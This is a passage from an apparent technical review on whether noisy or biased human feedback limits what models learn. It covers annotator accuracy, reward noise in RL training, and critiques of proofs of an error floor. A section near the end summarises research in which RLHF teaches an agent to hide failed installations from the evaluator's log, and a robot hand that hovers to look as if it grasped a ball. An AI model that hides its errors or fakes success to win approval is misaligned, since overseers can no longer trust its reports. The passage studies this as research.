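Suppose annotators 1 and 2 agree 70% of the time, 1 and 3 agree 58%, and 2 and 3 agree 55%. The products c₁c₂, c₁c₃ and c₂c₃ are then 0.4, 0.16 and 0.1. So c₁² is 0.4 × 0.16 / 0.1 = 0.64, which makes c₁ 0.8 and means annotator 1 is right 90% of the time. The same steps give 75% for annotator 2 and 60% for annotator 3. A majority vote would be wrong 14.5% of the time. The best weighting here follows annotator 1 whenever the annotators disagree, and is wrong 10% of the time.

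Agreement data alone cannot rule out that all three annotators are usually wrong, so the method has to assume that most people do better than chance. It also treats agreement as competence. If annotators 2 and 3 were each right 75% of the time but always made the same mistakes, this calculation would estimate their accuracy at 100% and lower annotator 1's to 70%.

### A chess model that outplayed its teachers

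If random mistakes cancel out, a model trained only on people's behaviour should sometimes do better than any of those people. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested this with chess. The researchers took about a billion games from the online server Lichess and trained three networks to predict the moves. The first network's training games came only from players rated up to 1,000, the second's from players up to 1,300 and the third's from players up to 1,500. The networks were given the moves and result of each game, but never the board, the rules or the players' ratings. The researchers then rated each network over 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish, set to three strengths.

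The first two networks reached a rating of about 1,500, well above that of any player whose games they were trained on, but only when the temperature was low. Temperature controls how a model chooses among its predictions. At 1, the network plays each move as often as it predicts the players would, while at 0.001 it almost always plays the move it predicts is most likely. Zhang and colleagues prove that a perfect imitator cannot beat the best of its teachers at a temperature of 1 if every teacher contributes equally in every position, because it then performs at their average level. Lowering the temperature instead amounts to taking a majority vote.

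Suppose 40% of players find the best move in a position and the rest scatter among several blunders, none chosen by more than 20%. An imitator plays the best move 40% of the time at temperature 1 and every time at a temperature near zero. Zhang and colleagues found this pattern when they used Stockfish to assess the weakest network's moves. Lowering the temperature raised the share of positions in which the network chose Stockfish's preferred move from 22.6% to 29.6%. Its estimated chance of winning rose by only about 2 percentage points on average, with much larger gains in a few positions.

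The third network did not surpass its 1,500-rated teachers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these players' mistakes were less varied, and in positions common enough to compare, the stronger players' moves did differ less from one another. A player rated 1,000 may resemble a 1,500 player who blunders at random, but random blunders don't explain the gap between 1,500 and 2,000 players in the same way. If 45% of players make the same tempting blunder and 40% find the right move, a low temperature makes the network blunder every time. So the experiment is good evidence that the skill of individual teachers doesn't limit the network's, but the network still repeats their error when their most common move is wrong. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that removing noise leads to ideas beyond a human expert's.

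### Training on deliberately wrong rewards

Chess moves are demonstrations. The cleanest tests of noisy rewards use tasks where a program can check the answer, because researchers can then corrupt the verdicts by a known amount and still measure true accuracy. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) ask whether such noise changes only the speed of learning or also the final accuracy.

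They study group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less so. Let p be the probability that the model produces a wrong solution. In the simplest version of their analysis, it changes over time as

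dp/dt = −λ × (J / σ(p)) × p²(1 − p)², where J = TPR − FPR.

TPR is the true-positive rate, the share of correct solutions that earn the reward, and FPR is the false-positive rate, the share of wrong ones that do. λ is the learning rate, and σ(p) is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether p rises or falls. If J is above zero, p falls towards zero however noisy the rewards are. If J is zero, p doesn't change systematically, and if J is below zero, the model learns to be wrong. When verdicts are flipped equally often in both directions, J equals 1 − 2η, as before.

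To test this, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems, with eight solutions per problem. They flipped the verdict on each solution independently at set rates, ran each setting five times for 1,410 steps, and measured accuracy on 594 other problems. The model's accuracy was about 12.8% at the start.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Final accuracy |
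|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

The effect of training reversed at J = 0. The model still improved when the checker rejected 70% of correct solutions, but it lost its ability to do the task when the checker was slightly worse than chance. The equation also helps explain why the two settings with J = 0.3 differ, though this calculation isn't in the paper. At the starting accuracy, it gives 52% of the clean learning speed when all the errors are false negatives and 23% when they are all false positives. The actual gains were 40% and 22% of the clean gain. The fit is worse for J = 0.7, where the equation gives 52% and the actual gain was 72% of the clean gain.

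The experiment does not show that the noisy runs would reach the same accuracy as the clean one. They were less accurate after equal training, and Rad and colleagues say they remain "agnostic" about where the curves would end. Their analysis also implies that noise can slow learning considerably. With perfect rewards, the remaining error p eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time, so cutting it to a tenth takes about three times as long. If the checker ever rejects correct solutions, p falls only as 1/t, and the same improvement takes ten times as long.

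Rad and colleagues switched off RLHF's usual penalty for moving away from the reference model. With the penalty on, the error rate in their equation settles where the reward and the penalty balance. Noise weakens the reward signal, which slows learning and, unless developers relax the penalty, also leaves the final error rate closer to where it started.

If the error rates are known, developers can correct for them here too. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, adapt the approach of Natarajan and colleagues to rewards. Their backward correction replaces an observed reward R of 0 or 1 with

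(R − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁),

where ρ₀ is now the false-positive rate and ρ₁ the false-negative rate. With rates of 0.1 and 0.2, an accepted solution scores 1.29 and a rejected one −0.14, which average to exactly 1 for correct solutions and 0 for wrong ones. The forward correction instead gives accepted solutions a weight of ρ₁ and rejected ones a weight of ρ₁ − 1. These weights average to zero for correct solutions and are negative for wrong ones, so the model learns by moving away from its errors. This version needs only the false-negative rate, and it avoids dividing by a number that gets close to zero when noise is heavy.

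Cai and colleagues also tried the forward correction on a real checker that often rejected correct maths answers written in an unexpected form. A small language model re-examined a sample of the rejections to estimate the false-negative rate. The correction raised four models' average accuracy on six maths benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.4 percentage points over the uncorrected checker. In a harsher test, the false-negative rate was 5% for some answer formats and 45% for others, and the same solution to the same problem always got the same verdict. Uncorrected training lowered accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%, while the two corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%. The drop without correction is hard to reconcile with Rad and colleagues' prediction, because in every format correct solutions were still more likely than wrong ones to be rewarded.

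The sharpest challenge to this case is *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026). Some earlier studies reported that models learn almost as well from wrong reference answers as from right ones. Zhu and Kang re-checked one of the datasets and found that at least 16% of its supposedly wrong answers were right. After they removed these, a model trained only on wrong answers was 8–10% less accurate than one trained on correct answers. With half the answers wrong, accuracy was 3.1–7.3% lower, and none of five improved algorithms recovered the lost accuracy, including the forward correction given the true noise rate.

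They also looked at mistakes people had made. In a random sample of 600 problems from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, they found and corrected errors in 372. Five models trained on the corrected version were 5.7–12.1% more accurate than the same models trained on the original.

Zhu and Kang's experiment differs from the other two in how its errors repeat. Rad and colleagues decided at random, separately for each solution, whether to flip the verdict, so a wrong answer that earned a reward once might earn nothing the next time. In the harsher test by Cai and colleagues, the same text always got the same verdict, but a reworded solution could get a different one. A wrong reference answer rewards the same mistake every time the model makes it, however the solution is worded. On that question J is negative, even if it is positive on average, and further training only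 reinforces the error. Zhu and Kang also took the wrong maths answers from the model they then trained, so those answers rewarded mistakes it was already inclined to make.

Averaging across questions could still cancel the errors in the reference answers if those errors were unrelated. Zhu and Kang varied the share of wrong answers but not the number of questions, so their results don't show whether wrong answers set a floor on error or only increase the number of labels needed. They do show that training again on the same flawed data is no substitute for new judgements.

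### Networks that memorise wrong labels

Angluin and Laird's learner picks the rule from a fixed list that disagrees with the fewest labels. A large neural network can do worse by memorizing every training label, including the annotators' mistakes, which brings its training error to zero.

Schonfeld and Wisnia (2026), in *Learning under noisy supervision is governed by a feedback–truth gap*, measured how much harm this does. For neural networks, the gap is accuracy on the noisy training labels minus accuracy on held-out examples. Their main benchmark covers 30 datasets and 2,700 training runs at several noise rates. With 40% of labels wrong, ordinary dense networks kept improving on the training labels but fell behind on the held-out examples. At that noise rate, a network with a restricted, sparsely connected layer did better than the dense one on 93% of the datasets, compared with 57% when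 the labels were clean.

They also compared four training methods on the same 30 datasets with 40% noise. The median accuracy on held-out examples was:

| Method | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| Dense network | 64.6% |
| Forward loss correction | 70.5% |
| Sparse network | 77.0% |
| Co-teaching | 80.6% |

In co-teaching, two networks train together, and each trains on the examples the other fits most easily, which are less likely to be mislabeled. Co-teaching was 16 percentage points more accurate than the dense network, with no new information from people. At least that much of the dense network's error therefore came from how it used the labels, not from a limit on the information people supplied.

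Schonfeld and Wisnia nevertheless call the gap "a fundamental constraint on learning under noisy supervision". Their theoretical model has one process that follows the feedback quickly and another that tracks the truth slowly. After a change of size Δ in the true state, the gap between them is

gap(t) = Δ(e^(−a·t) − e^(−b·t)),

where a is the slow rate and b the fast one. This is positive at every moment after the change, which is the sense in which the gap is inevitable. But it also shrinks to zero as time passes. In an experiment with 292 people choosing between two options whose pay-offs sometimes swapped, the gap closed within about 20 choices. Neither result amounts to an error floor. The networks' gap did persist, because they kept training on a fixed set of labels that they were able to memorise. Memorisation is a strong reason to distrust the label counts in learning theory as forecasts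 for real networks, but it doesn't refute the claim that more independent labels would help.

### Where averaging stops working

The number of labels needed rises steeply as the share of mistaken judgements approaches half. At a flip rate of 0.45 the factor 1/(1 − 2η)² is 100, at 0.49 it is 2,500, and at 0.5 no number of labels is enough. Above 0.5, a learner that assumes most labels are correct becomes more confident in the wrong answer as labels are added, as in the run with J = −0.1.

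Judges' accuracy on each kind of question matters, because a good average can hide poor accuracy on one kind. Suppose judges are again right 75% of the time overall, but share a blind spot on a fifth of questions, where they are right only 30% of the time, compared with 86% on the rest. A majority vote of twenty-five judges, which cut the error to 0.3% when mistakes were independent of the question, is now wrong on almost 20% of questions. Adding a thousand more judges would leave the error at 20%, because the majority is already right on nearly every ordinary question and wrong on nearly every question in the blind spot.

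## The case that the limit lies in what evaluators miss or misjudge

Some researchers think the real limit on human feedback comes from blind spots that evaluators share, which cause errors that adding more evaluators cannot remove. They accept that random mistakes average out, but argue that a floor on error remains when people make the same mistake on the same kind of case, or when their feedback would be the same whichever answer was right. They think the number of bits a click can hold matters much less.

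### Mistakes that every judge shares

Suppose each judge picks the better answer with probability 0.75 on nine questions in ten. On the other one, the worse answer is so well written that each judge picks it with probability 0.75. The judges vote independently, and the majority decides.

| Judges per question | Majority wrong on ordinary questions | Majority wrong on misleading questions | Wrong overall |
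|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 75% | 30% |
| 5 | 10% | 90% | 18% |
| 25 | 0.3% | 99.7% | 10.3% |
| 1,001 | almost 0% | almost 100% | 10.0% |

The error settles at 10%, the share of misleading questions.

The problem doesn't show up in the votes, because they split about 75 to 25 on both kinds of question and any two judges therefore agree equally often on each. Dawid and Skene's method, which estimates accuracy from agreement, would put each judge's accuracy at 75% when it is really 70%.

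More votes from the same judges don't lower this floor, because they don't reveal which questions are misleading. A learner that knew could reverse the votes on those questions and get almost every question right, so the floor doesn't come from a shortage of bits.

### Two rules that fit the same examples

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved a general limit for mistakes that follow a pattern. In their model, each example has a fixed probability ν of being an error. When an error occurs, an adversary who knows the right rule chooses what the learner sees instead. Their first theorem says that no learner can guarantee an error below ε unless

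ν < ε / (1 + ε).

For instance, the learner can guarantee an error below 10% only if fewer than 9.1% of its examples are corrupt. The theorem holds for any algorithm and any number of examples.

The proof constructs two rules that lead to identical data. In the lease example, suppose a learner receives samples of good and bad answers. The good answers are either those that mention the winter clause (the completeness rule) or those that are friendly (the warmth rule). The two rules agree about answers that are both complete and warm, and about those that are neither.

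Suppose first that the completeness rule is right, and that 90% of good answers are also warm while 10% are cold. The adversary replaces one good example in eleven with an answer that is warm but incomplete. The learner's examples of good answers are then

- 81.8% complete and warm
- 9.1% complete but cold
- 9.1% warm but incomplete.

If the warmth rule is right instead, the adversary inserts answers that are complete but cold, and the proportions are exactly the same. A similar substitution makes the bad examples match. The learner has to decide whether complete but cold answers are good, and either choice makes it misclassify 10% of the good or bad answers under one of the two rules.

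Random errors are far less harmful. Angluin and Laird's learner can reach any accuracy with flip rates close to one half, whereas the tolerable error rate here is slightly below the target error. Kearns and Li show that, for a finite list of rules, picking the rule with the fewest disagreements keeps error below ε if ν is less than ε/4 and there are enough examples. If 2% of examples are corrupt, no learner can guarantee an error below about 2%, but this simple method can guarantee about 8%.

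Learning also takes many more examples when ν is just below the limit. According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, a learner needs at least on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ examples, where Δ is how far ν is below the limit and d measures how flexible the rules are. Cutting Δ to a tenth multiplies the first term by a hundred.

Although the theorem describes the worst case and annotators are not trying to fool anyone, the adversary in the proof behaves much like annotators who prefer warmth. He presents warm, incomplete answers as good and cold, complete ones as bad. The model does let him replace the answer that the learner sees, which an annotator can only misjudge. But it is lenient in another respect, because chance determines which examples he may corrupt, while people's mistakes cluster on particular cases. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*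 (2025) compares this model with a "nasty" one, in which the adversary also chooses which examples to corrupt, and notes that learning is then at least as hard.

### Close answers and hidden differences

Xing explains why evaluators might share mistakes. Checking an answer takes effort, so people look at what is cheap to check, such as fluency and length, and may miss what is expensive to check. The model is

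P(A preferred to B) = σ(η + β·Δ).

Here Δ is the difference in value between A and B that the evaluator would find after considering everything relevant. The attention multiplier β, which is at least zero, measures how strongly that difference affects the choice. The default η is a pull towards one answer that doesn't depend on Δ, such as a preference for the answer on the left or for a familiar format. Both β and η can vary between comparisons. When β = 1 and η = 0, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

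The formula comes from rational inattention, an economic theory in which people gather information only while it is worth the cost. If each unit of information costs κ, β is 1/κ. Xing derives this form for one situation and otherwise offers it as a simplification motivated by the theory.

In the model, annotators can split almost evenly either because two answers are close in value or because few annotators notice the difference between them. If two answers about a lease differ in value by only 0.3 and annotators pay full attention (β = 1), 57% will choose the better one. If the answers differ by 3 but the difference lies in a clause that few people check (β = 0.1), 57% will again choose the better one. A Bradley–Terry fit assigns a gap of 0.3 in both cases. Xing considers the second case more dangerous for AI safety, since a subtly misleading answer is likely to produce such a vote.

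Low attention on its own only slows learning. Suppose a learner knows β, there is no default, and it must determine whether Δ is +δ or −δ. To keep its chance of error at or below a, it needs at least

n ≥ 2(1 − 2a)² / (βδ · tanh(βδ/2))

labels. When βδ is small, the hyperbolic tangent is close to βδ/2, so the required number grows as 1/β². For a gap of 1 and a 5% chance of error, the bound is 4 labels at β = 1 and 325 at β = 0.1. A majority vote actually needs more, 11 labels and about 1,080 by direct calculation, but the ratio is again about a hundred. One careful judgement is therefore worth about a hundred careless ones.

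There is still an error floor only if β is zero or a default interferes. A default can do more harm than low attention. In the hidden-clause example, if the other answer's smooth prose adds a default of −1, the share choosing the better answer falls from 57% to 33%. More votes then make the wrong result more certain.

### Every majority right, but the ranking wrong

Uneven attention can mislead a reward model even when there are no defaults and most people choose correctly on every pair. Xing shows this with three answers, A, B and C, whose true values are 2, 1 and 0. The table gives one version of the example, in which each pair is compared equally often. The last column, calculated for this report, gives the predictions of a Bradley–Terry model fitted to unlimited votes.

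| Pair | True gap | Attention β | Share choosing the better answer | Share predicted by the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A against C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |
| B against C | 1 | 2 | 88% | 75% |

The fitted scores are 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so the reward model ranks B first although 60% of people prefer A. This could happen if careful annotators judged B against C while hurried ones judged the other pairs.

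The error arises because the differences between scores have to add up. In log odds, A beats B by 0.4 and B beats C by 2, so A should beat C by 2.4, but the actual margin is only 0.4. Xing proves that a Bradley–Terry model can match the votes exactly only if the log odds sum to zero around every such loop. When they don't, the fitted scores can't match every pair, and here B's large win over C pulls B's score above A's. If β were the same for every pair, all the gaps would shrink or grow together and the ranking would be correct.

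More votes would not correct this mistake, but counting how many pairs each answer wins would, because it puts A first. The Bradley–Terry model does not recover the right ranking even though the votes contain it.

### Why more labels cannot separate value from attention

Xing goes on to prove that no method can recover the true values from votes alone without further assumptions. If 75% of annotators choose A over B, the log odds are 1.1. At least three explanations fit:

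| True gap (A minus B) | Attention β | Default η | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1 | 0 | A is somewhat better, and people notice |
| 11 | 0.1 | 0 | A is far better, and most people miss why |
| −1 | 1 | 2.1 | B is better, but something pulls people towards A |

In general, if ℓ stands for the observed log odds, any values v_A and v_B and any level of attention will fit the vote when

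η = ℓ − β(v_A − v_B).

A million more votes would make the 75% estimate more precise but wouldn't help decide between the three explanations. A larger reward model wouldn't help either, because the target can't be identified from the votes.

How much this matters depends on the defaults. If they are all zero, the votes still show which answer in each pair is better, but not by how much. The stronger conclusion, that the votes don't establish even which answer is better, comes from allowing every pair its own default, and a model with that much freedom can fit any votes. Developers can rule out some defaults by experiment, for example by showing the same pair in both orders to measure the bias towards the left-hand answer. A bias towards friendly prose is harder to detect, because it favours the same answer in either order.

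### Traces in real comparisons

Xing looked for inconsistent loops in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two language models. The dataset contains 57,477 comparisons between 64 models. Xing removed ties, which made up 31% of the votes, and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes. This left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models.

Even the best-fitting set of scores left 4.2% of the variation in the log odds unexplained. Chance alone would leave some unexplained, so Xing simulated 2,000 datasets in which the Bradley–Terry model was exactly right. The unexplained share averaged 2.5% in these simulations and exceeded 3.5% in only one in twenty. The probability of a share at least as large as the real one was 0.008 if the model was right.

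The effect is therefore probably real but small. Using the best scores instead of the actual vote shares loses 0.0034 bits per comparison, or perhaps 0.0013 after allowing for sampling noise. Counting each tie as half a win for both models weakens the result (p = 0.06). Uneven attention is only one possible cause. The votes cover many prompts and many voters, so a model strong at coding but weak at poetry could create loops even if everyone paid full attention.

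This test also cannot detect a default that all voters share, which is the kind that should worry developers most. If all voters like friendly prose, every friendly answer gets the same bonus in every comparison. The loops still sum to zero, so the dataset can pass the test perfectly while the score wrongly includes a bonus for friendliness.

The second study concerns the people who compared tilted bars. Their choices revealed almost nothing about how much closer one bar was to the target angle than the other. One response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of that difference, hundreds of times as much as one choice. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Attention, or something that acts like it, also varied between people. The same difference changed the log odds six times as much for the most sensitive participant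 as for the least.

The researchers who collected the data also tracked where people looked. Each extra second looking at a bar was associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log odds of choosing it, about the same as a full step in quality. This resembles the effect of a default, although people may also look longer at an option because they are already leaning towards it.

Xing suggests that annotation platforms record response times to help distinguish close answers from hidden differences. That might work when an annotator senses a difference but struggles to judge it. An annotator who never notices the winter clause has no reason to slow down. The bar experiment didn't test this case, because both bars were in plain view.

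### Two worlds with the same labels

Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, tries to calculate what a blind spot costs. A share h of cases are hard, and there are two possible worlds. In the first, labels on hard cases favour the better action with probability ½ + b, and in the second with probability ½ − b. On all other cases the labels are coin flips. The worlds have different rewards on the hard cases, and a learner that follows the wrong world's best policy loses g on average. Gaikwad proves that after n labels the learner's expected loss, in whichever world is worse for it, is at least

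(g/4) × e^(−n·h·κ), where κ = 4b · atanh(2b).

This bound falls to zero as labels accumulate, so the theorem as stated doesn't establish a floor, despite the paper's subtitle, "Why the Gap Always Wins". With 5% of cases hard and b at 0.1, the bound starts at a quarter of g and is below half a percent of g after 1,000 labels.

However, the construction does contain a floor on error, which the paper misses. Suppose action A is better than action B on a hard case in the first world, and labellers choose A 60% of the time. In the second world the rewards are reversed, so B is better, but labellers choose B only 40% of the time and A the other 60%. Because the labels have the same distribution in both worlds, the learner can't tell which world it is in, however many labels it collects. It must therefore lose at least g/2 in at least one of the worlds.

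The same check undermines the remedy. Gaikwad argues that a learner can succeed if an oracle tells it which cases are hard, because it can then focus its questions on them and take a majority vote. The proof assumes that the average label on hard cases differs between the worlds, but with two actions, 60% of those labels favor A in either world. The learner needs to know which way the labels are biased, and in this construction the true answer to a single hard case would reveal that.

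### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Evaluators sometimes err because they were not shown what they needed to see. An AI agent may run hundreds of commands and present only a short log at the end. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what RLHF learns in that situation. In its model, the evaluator sees the log, forms a belief about what probably happened, and compares outcomes by their average value under that belief.

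In the paper's main example, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. Installing the drivers adds 1 point, installing CUDA adds 10, and a failed attempt at CUDA subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages so that a failure doesn't appear in the log. A hidden failure subtracts 1 point more than a visible one.

In one setting, the installation succeeds half the time. When the log shows only the drivers, the evaluator thinks the agent is equally likely to have stopped there, which is worth 1, or to have hidden a failure, which is worth −5, so he values the log at −2.

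| What the agent does after installing the drivers | True average value | Average value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Installs CUDA and shows errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 |

RLHF trains the agent to hide errors because the evaluator rates that behavior highest, even though he already thinks there is a 50% chance that a failure was hidden. Showing errors would score better only if he were more than 83% sure of a hidden failure.

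Greater suspicion causes a different mistake. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, so the agent should stop after installing the drivers. An evaluator who is 90% sure that a short log conceals a failure values stopping at −4.4. RLHF then selects an open attempt to install CUDA (true value −2.5) over stopping (true value 1). Lang and colleagues call this mistake overjustification, where the agent accepts a worse outcome to avoid looking bad, and they call the first mistake deceptive inflation. They prove that the policy RLHF selects must show at least one of these mistakes if each situation always produces the same log, the selected policy is not optimal in true value, and the truly best policy is not optimal by the evaluator's estimates.

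Standard RLHF treats the evaluator as if he saw everything, which is part of the problem. A learner that knew what he saw and believed could interpret his choices correctly, but Lang and colleagues prove that even a perfect model of the evaluator and unlimited comparisons may not be enough to identify his values. Two sets of values will produce the same choices if they differ only in ways that cancel out in the evaluator's beliefs.

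In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the evaluator's choices reveal only the average value of the two kinds of success. If he thinks the two are equally likely, his choices fit the true values, 11 for each, no better than they fit 21 for success with errors hidden and 1 for success with errors shown. A learner that settled on the second pair of values would hide errors.

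Hidden events don't always leave such an ambiguity. In a second example, the agent installs Python and then NumPy, a mathematics library. A successful NumPy installation leaves no message, so the evaluator cannot tell it from no attempt. His choices still determine the values, because the learner can infer from other comparisons what installing Python alone is worth and work out the rest from that.

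Lang and colleagues tried both methods in four small simulations. Standard RLHF never found the best policy, while a learner that modelled the evaluator's partial view found it in three and failed in the setting shown in the table. In one of the three successes, their theory also left the values ambiguous, and they attribute that success to luck. The learner knew the simulated evaluator's beliefs exactly, which it would not with a person. They prove that a slightly wrong model of the beliefs leads to only slightly wrong values, provided no ambiguity remains.

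*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops this idea for tasks that are too complex for people to check fully. In an example it takes from an earlier experiment, a simulated robot hand moved in front of a ball, and evaluators approved because they thought it had grasped the ball. A learner that links their approval to the hand's actual position learns to hover in front of balls, while one that links it to what the evaluators believed learns that grasping is good. The paper represents a belief as a list of features, each with a strength, but acknowledges that nobody can model people's beliefs precisely in practice, since there is no explicit list of the features they use. The approach therefore adds a second unknown, what people believe, to the original one, what they value, unless developers can learn about beliefs from something other than the same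 feedback.

### Preferences or mistakes

The same difficulty arises in any attempt to infer people's preferences from their behavior. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function, which represents what he wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all his biases. An observer sees only the actions. In Xing's model, attention and defaults correspond to the planner.

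They prove in their first theorem that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. The one-line proof is that, whatever the person does, some planner ignores the reward and produces exactly those actions. An annotator who picks the warmer lease answer may value warmth, or he may value completeness and have missed the winter clause. He may even want the tenant to be misinformed but be so bad at pursuing this that he usually helps her. Observing him on more leases doesn't settle which of these he wants, because for each one some planner fits everything he does.

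Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when faced with so many explanations, fails here. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Some of the simplest explanations are absurd, such as that a person wants nothing and acts by fixed habit, or that his only desire is to do exactly what he does. Any sensible explanation can also be reversed, so that the person wants the opposite and plans in reverse, by adding only two minus signs to the program.

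This part of the argument is less rigorous than the first theorem. A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so the sensible explanation could be the shortest in a contrived language. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore claim the result only for "reasonable" languages, a term with no agreed definition.

Their argument also doesn't show that learning from people is hopeless. Every practical method assumes something about the planner. The Bradley–Terry model, for example, assumes that people choose the better answer more often than not. The theorem means that such assumptions cannot come from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call them normative assumptions, and point out that people must share many of them, since people often agree on when someone else is being irrational. If an annotator rereads the lease, finds the winter clause and changes his vote, most people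 would take the second vote as the better guide to what he wants, but they could not infer that from the two votes alone.

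## Whether the proofs of a universal floor hold

Rodriguez Dominguez claims that human feedback sets a floor on error whenever it is not sufficient for the target, meaning that some information about the target is lost on the way to the learner. This is more general than the point that shared mistakes, unlike random ones, don't average out. A click almost always loses some information, so if he is right, nearly all human feedback sets a floor. Cao makes a similar claim about feedback of limited capacity. Both claims fail in simple cases, although a narrower one holds. The counterexamples below do not come from published sources.

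### A theorem that assumes the gap

Theorem 1 in Rodriguez Dominguez is valid, but it assumes most of its conclusion. Its third assumption is that even the best fit to people's feedback falls short on the true task, and the proof doesn't explain why.

A conditional theorem can still be useful because it gives developers something specific to check, which is whether the predictor that best fits the feedback is also the best at the task.

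However, the theorem covers only learners that treat the feedback as correct. In the earlier example of annotators who miss many policy violations, a learner that predicts the more frequent label calls every answer clean. Since 70% of the answers are violations, it errs 70% of the time. The best predictor errs 30% of the time, so the learner's excess risk is 40 percentage points however many labels it gets. A learner that corrects for the known error rates has no excess risk in the long run. Both learners have the same labels, so this floor comes from how the first learner uses them.

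Lost information also does not guarantee the third assumption. Rodriguez Dominguez tries to derive a floor from lost information alone in Theorem 4, his rate–distortion result, but the theorem is false as stated.

### Copy or reverse

Suppose each input X is a fair coin toss, 0 or 1, and the right answer Y* follows one of two equally likely rules, "copy" (Y* = X) or "reverse" (Y* = 1 − X). Annotators know the rule, but each label has an independent 25% chance of being wrong, so it carries 0.19 bits about the answer to its own case. If C_eff, the effective capacity of human supervision, is 0.19 bits, Theorem 4 implies that the learner must err at least 25% of the time.

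Yet the learner only has to count how often labels match inputs, which is about 75% of the time if the rule is copy and 25% if it is reverse. After 25 labels, the learner has a 0.3% chance of picking the wrong rule, and if it picks the right one, it answers every new input correctly. Its average error is therefore 0.3%, and more labels can bring this as close to zero as desired. The example satisfies the assumption that the learner gets all its information about the target in training from people, because the inputs alone contain no information about the rule.

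The proof goes wrong where it moves from the learner's parameters Θ to its guesses. It requires

R(D_Θ) ≤ I(Y*;Θ),

where D_Θ is the learner's average error and R the rate–distortion function. But the learner also sees the new input before it guesses, so the correct inequality is

R(D_Θ) ≤ I(Y*;Θ,X).

In this example the two right-hand sides are as far apart as possible. Someone who knows that the rule is copy but hasn't seen the input can only guess whether the answer is 0 or 1, and so can someone who sees the input but doesn't know the rule. Each piece alone carries zero bits about the answer, but together they carry the full bit. The faulty inequality therefore implies that even a learner that knows the rule perfectly must err half the time.

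A sound version counts bits about the rule instead of bits about a single answer. Nokleby and Beirami (2021), in *Information-Theoretic Bayes Risk Lower Bounds for Realizable Models*, write W for the parameters of the true rule and Zⁿ for the whole training set of n examples. A learner can reach an average excess risk of D only if

R(D) ≤ I(Zⁿ;W),

where R(D) is now the number of bits about the rule that such accuracy requires. The table applies this to the copy-or-reverse example.

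| Labels | Bits about the rule | Lowest error the sound bound allows | Learner's actual error | Lowest error by Theorem 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 5 | 0.61 | 7.5% | 10.4% | 25% |
| 25 | 0.99 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 25% |

Rodriguez Dominguez could reply that C_eff should mean the information in all the feedback together. The inequality is correct with that change and with the new input included. But C_eff then grows with the number of labels, so there is a floor only if that growth stops before the learner knows the rule.

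Information can grow slowly without creating a floor on error. Nokleby and colleagues found that, in their setting, the information a training set carries about the parameters grows only as the logarithm of the number of examples. Suppose the learner must find a cut-off between 0 and 1 that separates "no" from "yes". Nokleby and Beirami show that, in this case, a learner with I bits about the cut-off must err on at least a fraction 2^(−I)/(2e) of cases. This minimum is 0.6% at 5 bits and 0.02% at 10, and each further bit halves it. They also show that, under mild conditions, noise in the training labels has a negligible effect on how fast excess risk falls with the number of examples.

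Rodriguez Dominguez derives floors in six mathematical frameworks and attributes all of them to insufficient feedback. In the copy-or-reverse example, each label is insufficient but there is no floor, so a valid derivation of a floor in any framework must assume more than insufficient feedback.

### Noise drops out of the additive model

Rodriguez Dominguez writes the floor as a sum of three parts,

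γ_H = γ_noise + γ_pref + γ_sem,

for annotation noise, preference distortion and semantic compression. His own formula for numerical feedback doesn't support the first part. After cancelling Y*, the formula is

S = q_H(Y*) + b_H(X) + ε_H,

where the terms are the compressed target, the distortion and the zero-mean noise.

Take a learner that trains on squared loss and is flexible enough to represent any function of X. If it predicts f(X), its expected loss on a given input is

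E[(S − f(X))² | X] = Var(S | X) + (E[S | X] − f(X))².

The variance term is the same whatever the learner predicts, so the loss is lowest when f(X) equals E[S|X], the average feedback for that input. Since Y* is a function of X in his model, unlimited feedback leads the learner to

E[S | X] = q_H(Y*) + b_H(X).

The noise has disappeared. The remaining excess risk is the average of (q_H(Y*) − Y* + b_H(X))², which depends only on compression and distortion.

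The errors from compression and distortion don't simply add up either. In the earlier rating example, compression takes off 0.4 points and distortion adds 0.8. If raters liked the tone only half as much, distortion would add just 0.4, the two errors would cancel, and the learner would be exactly right.

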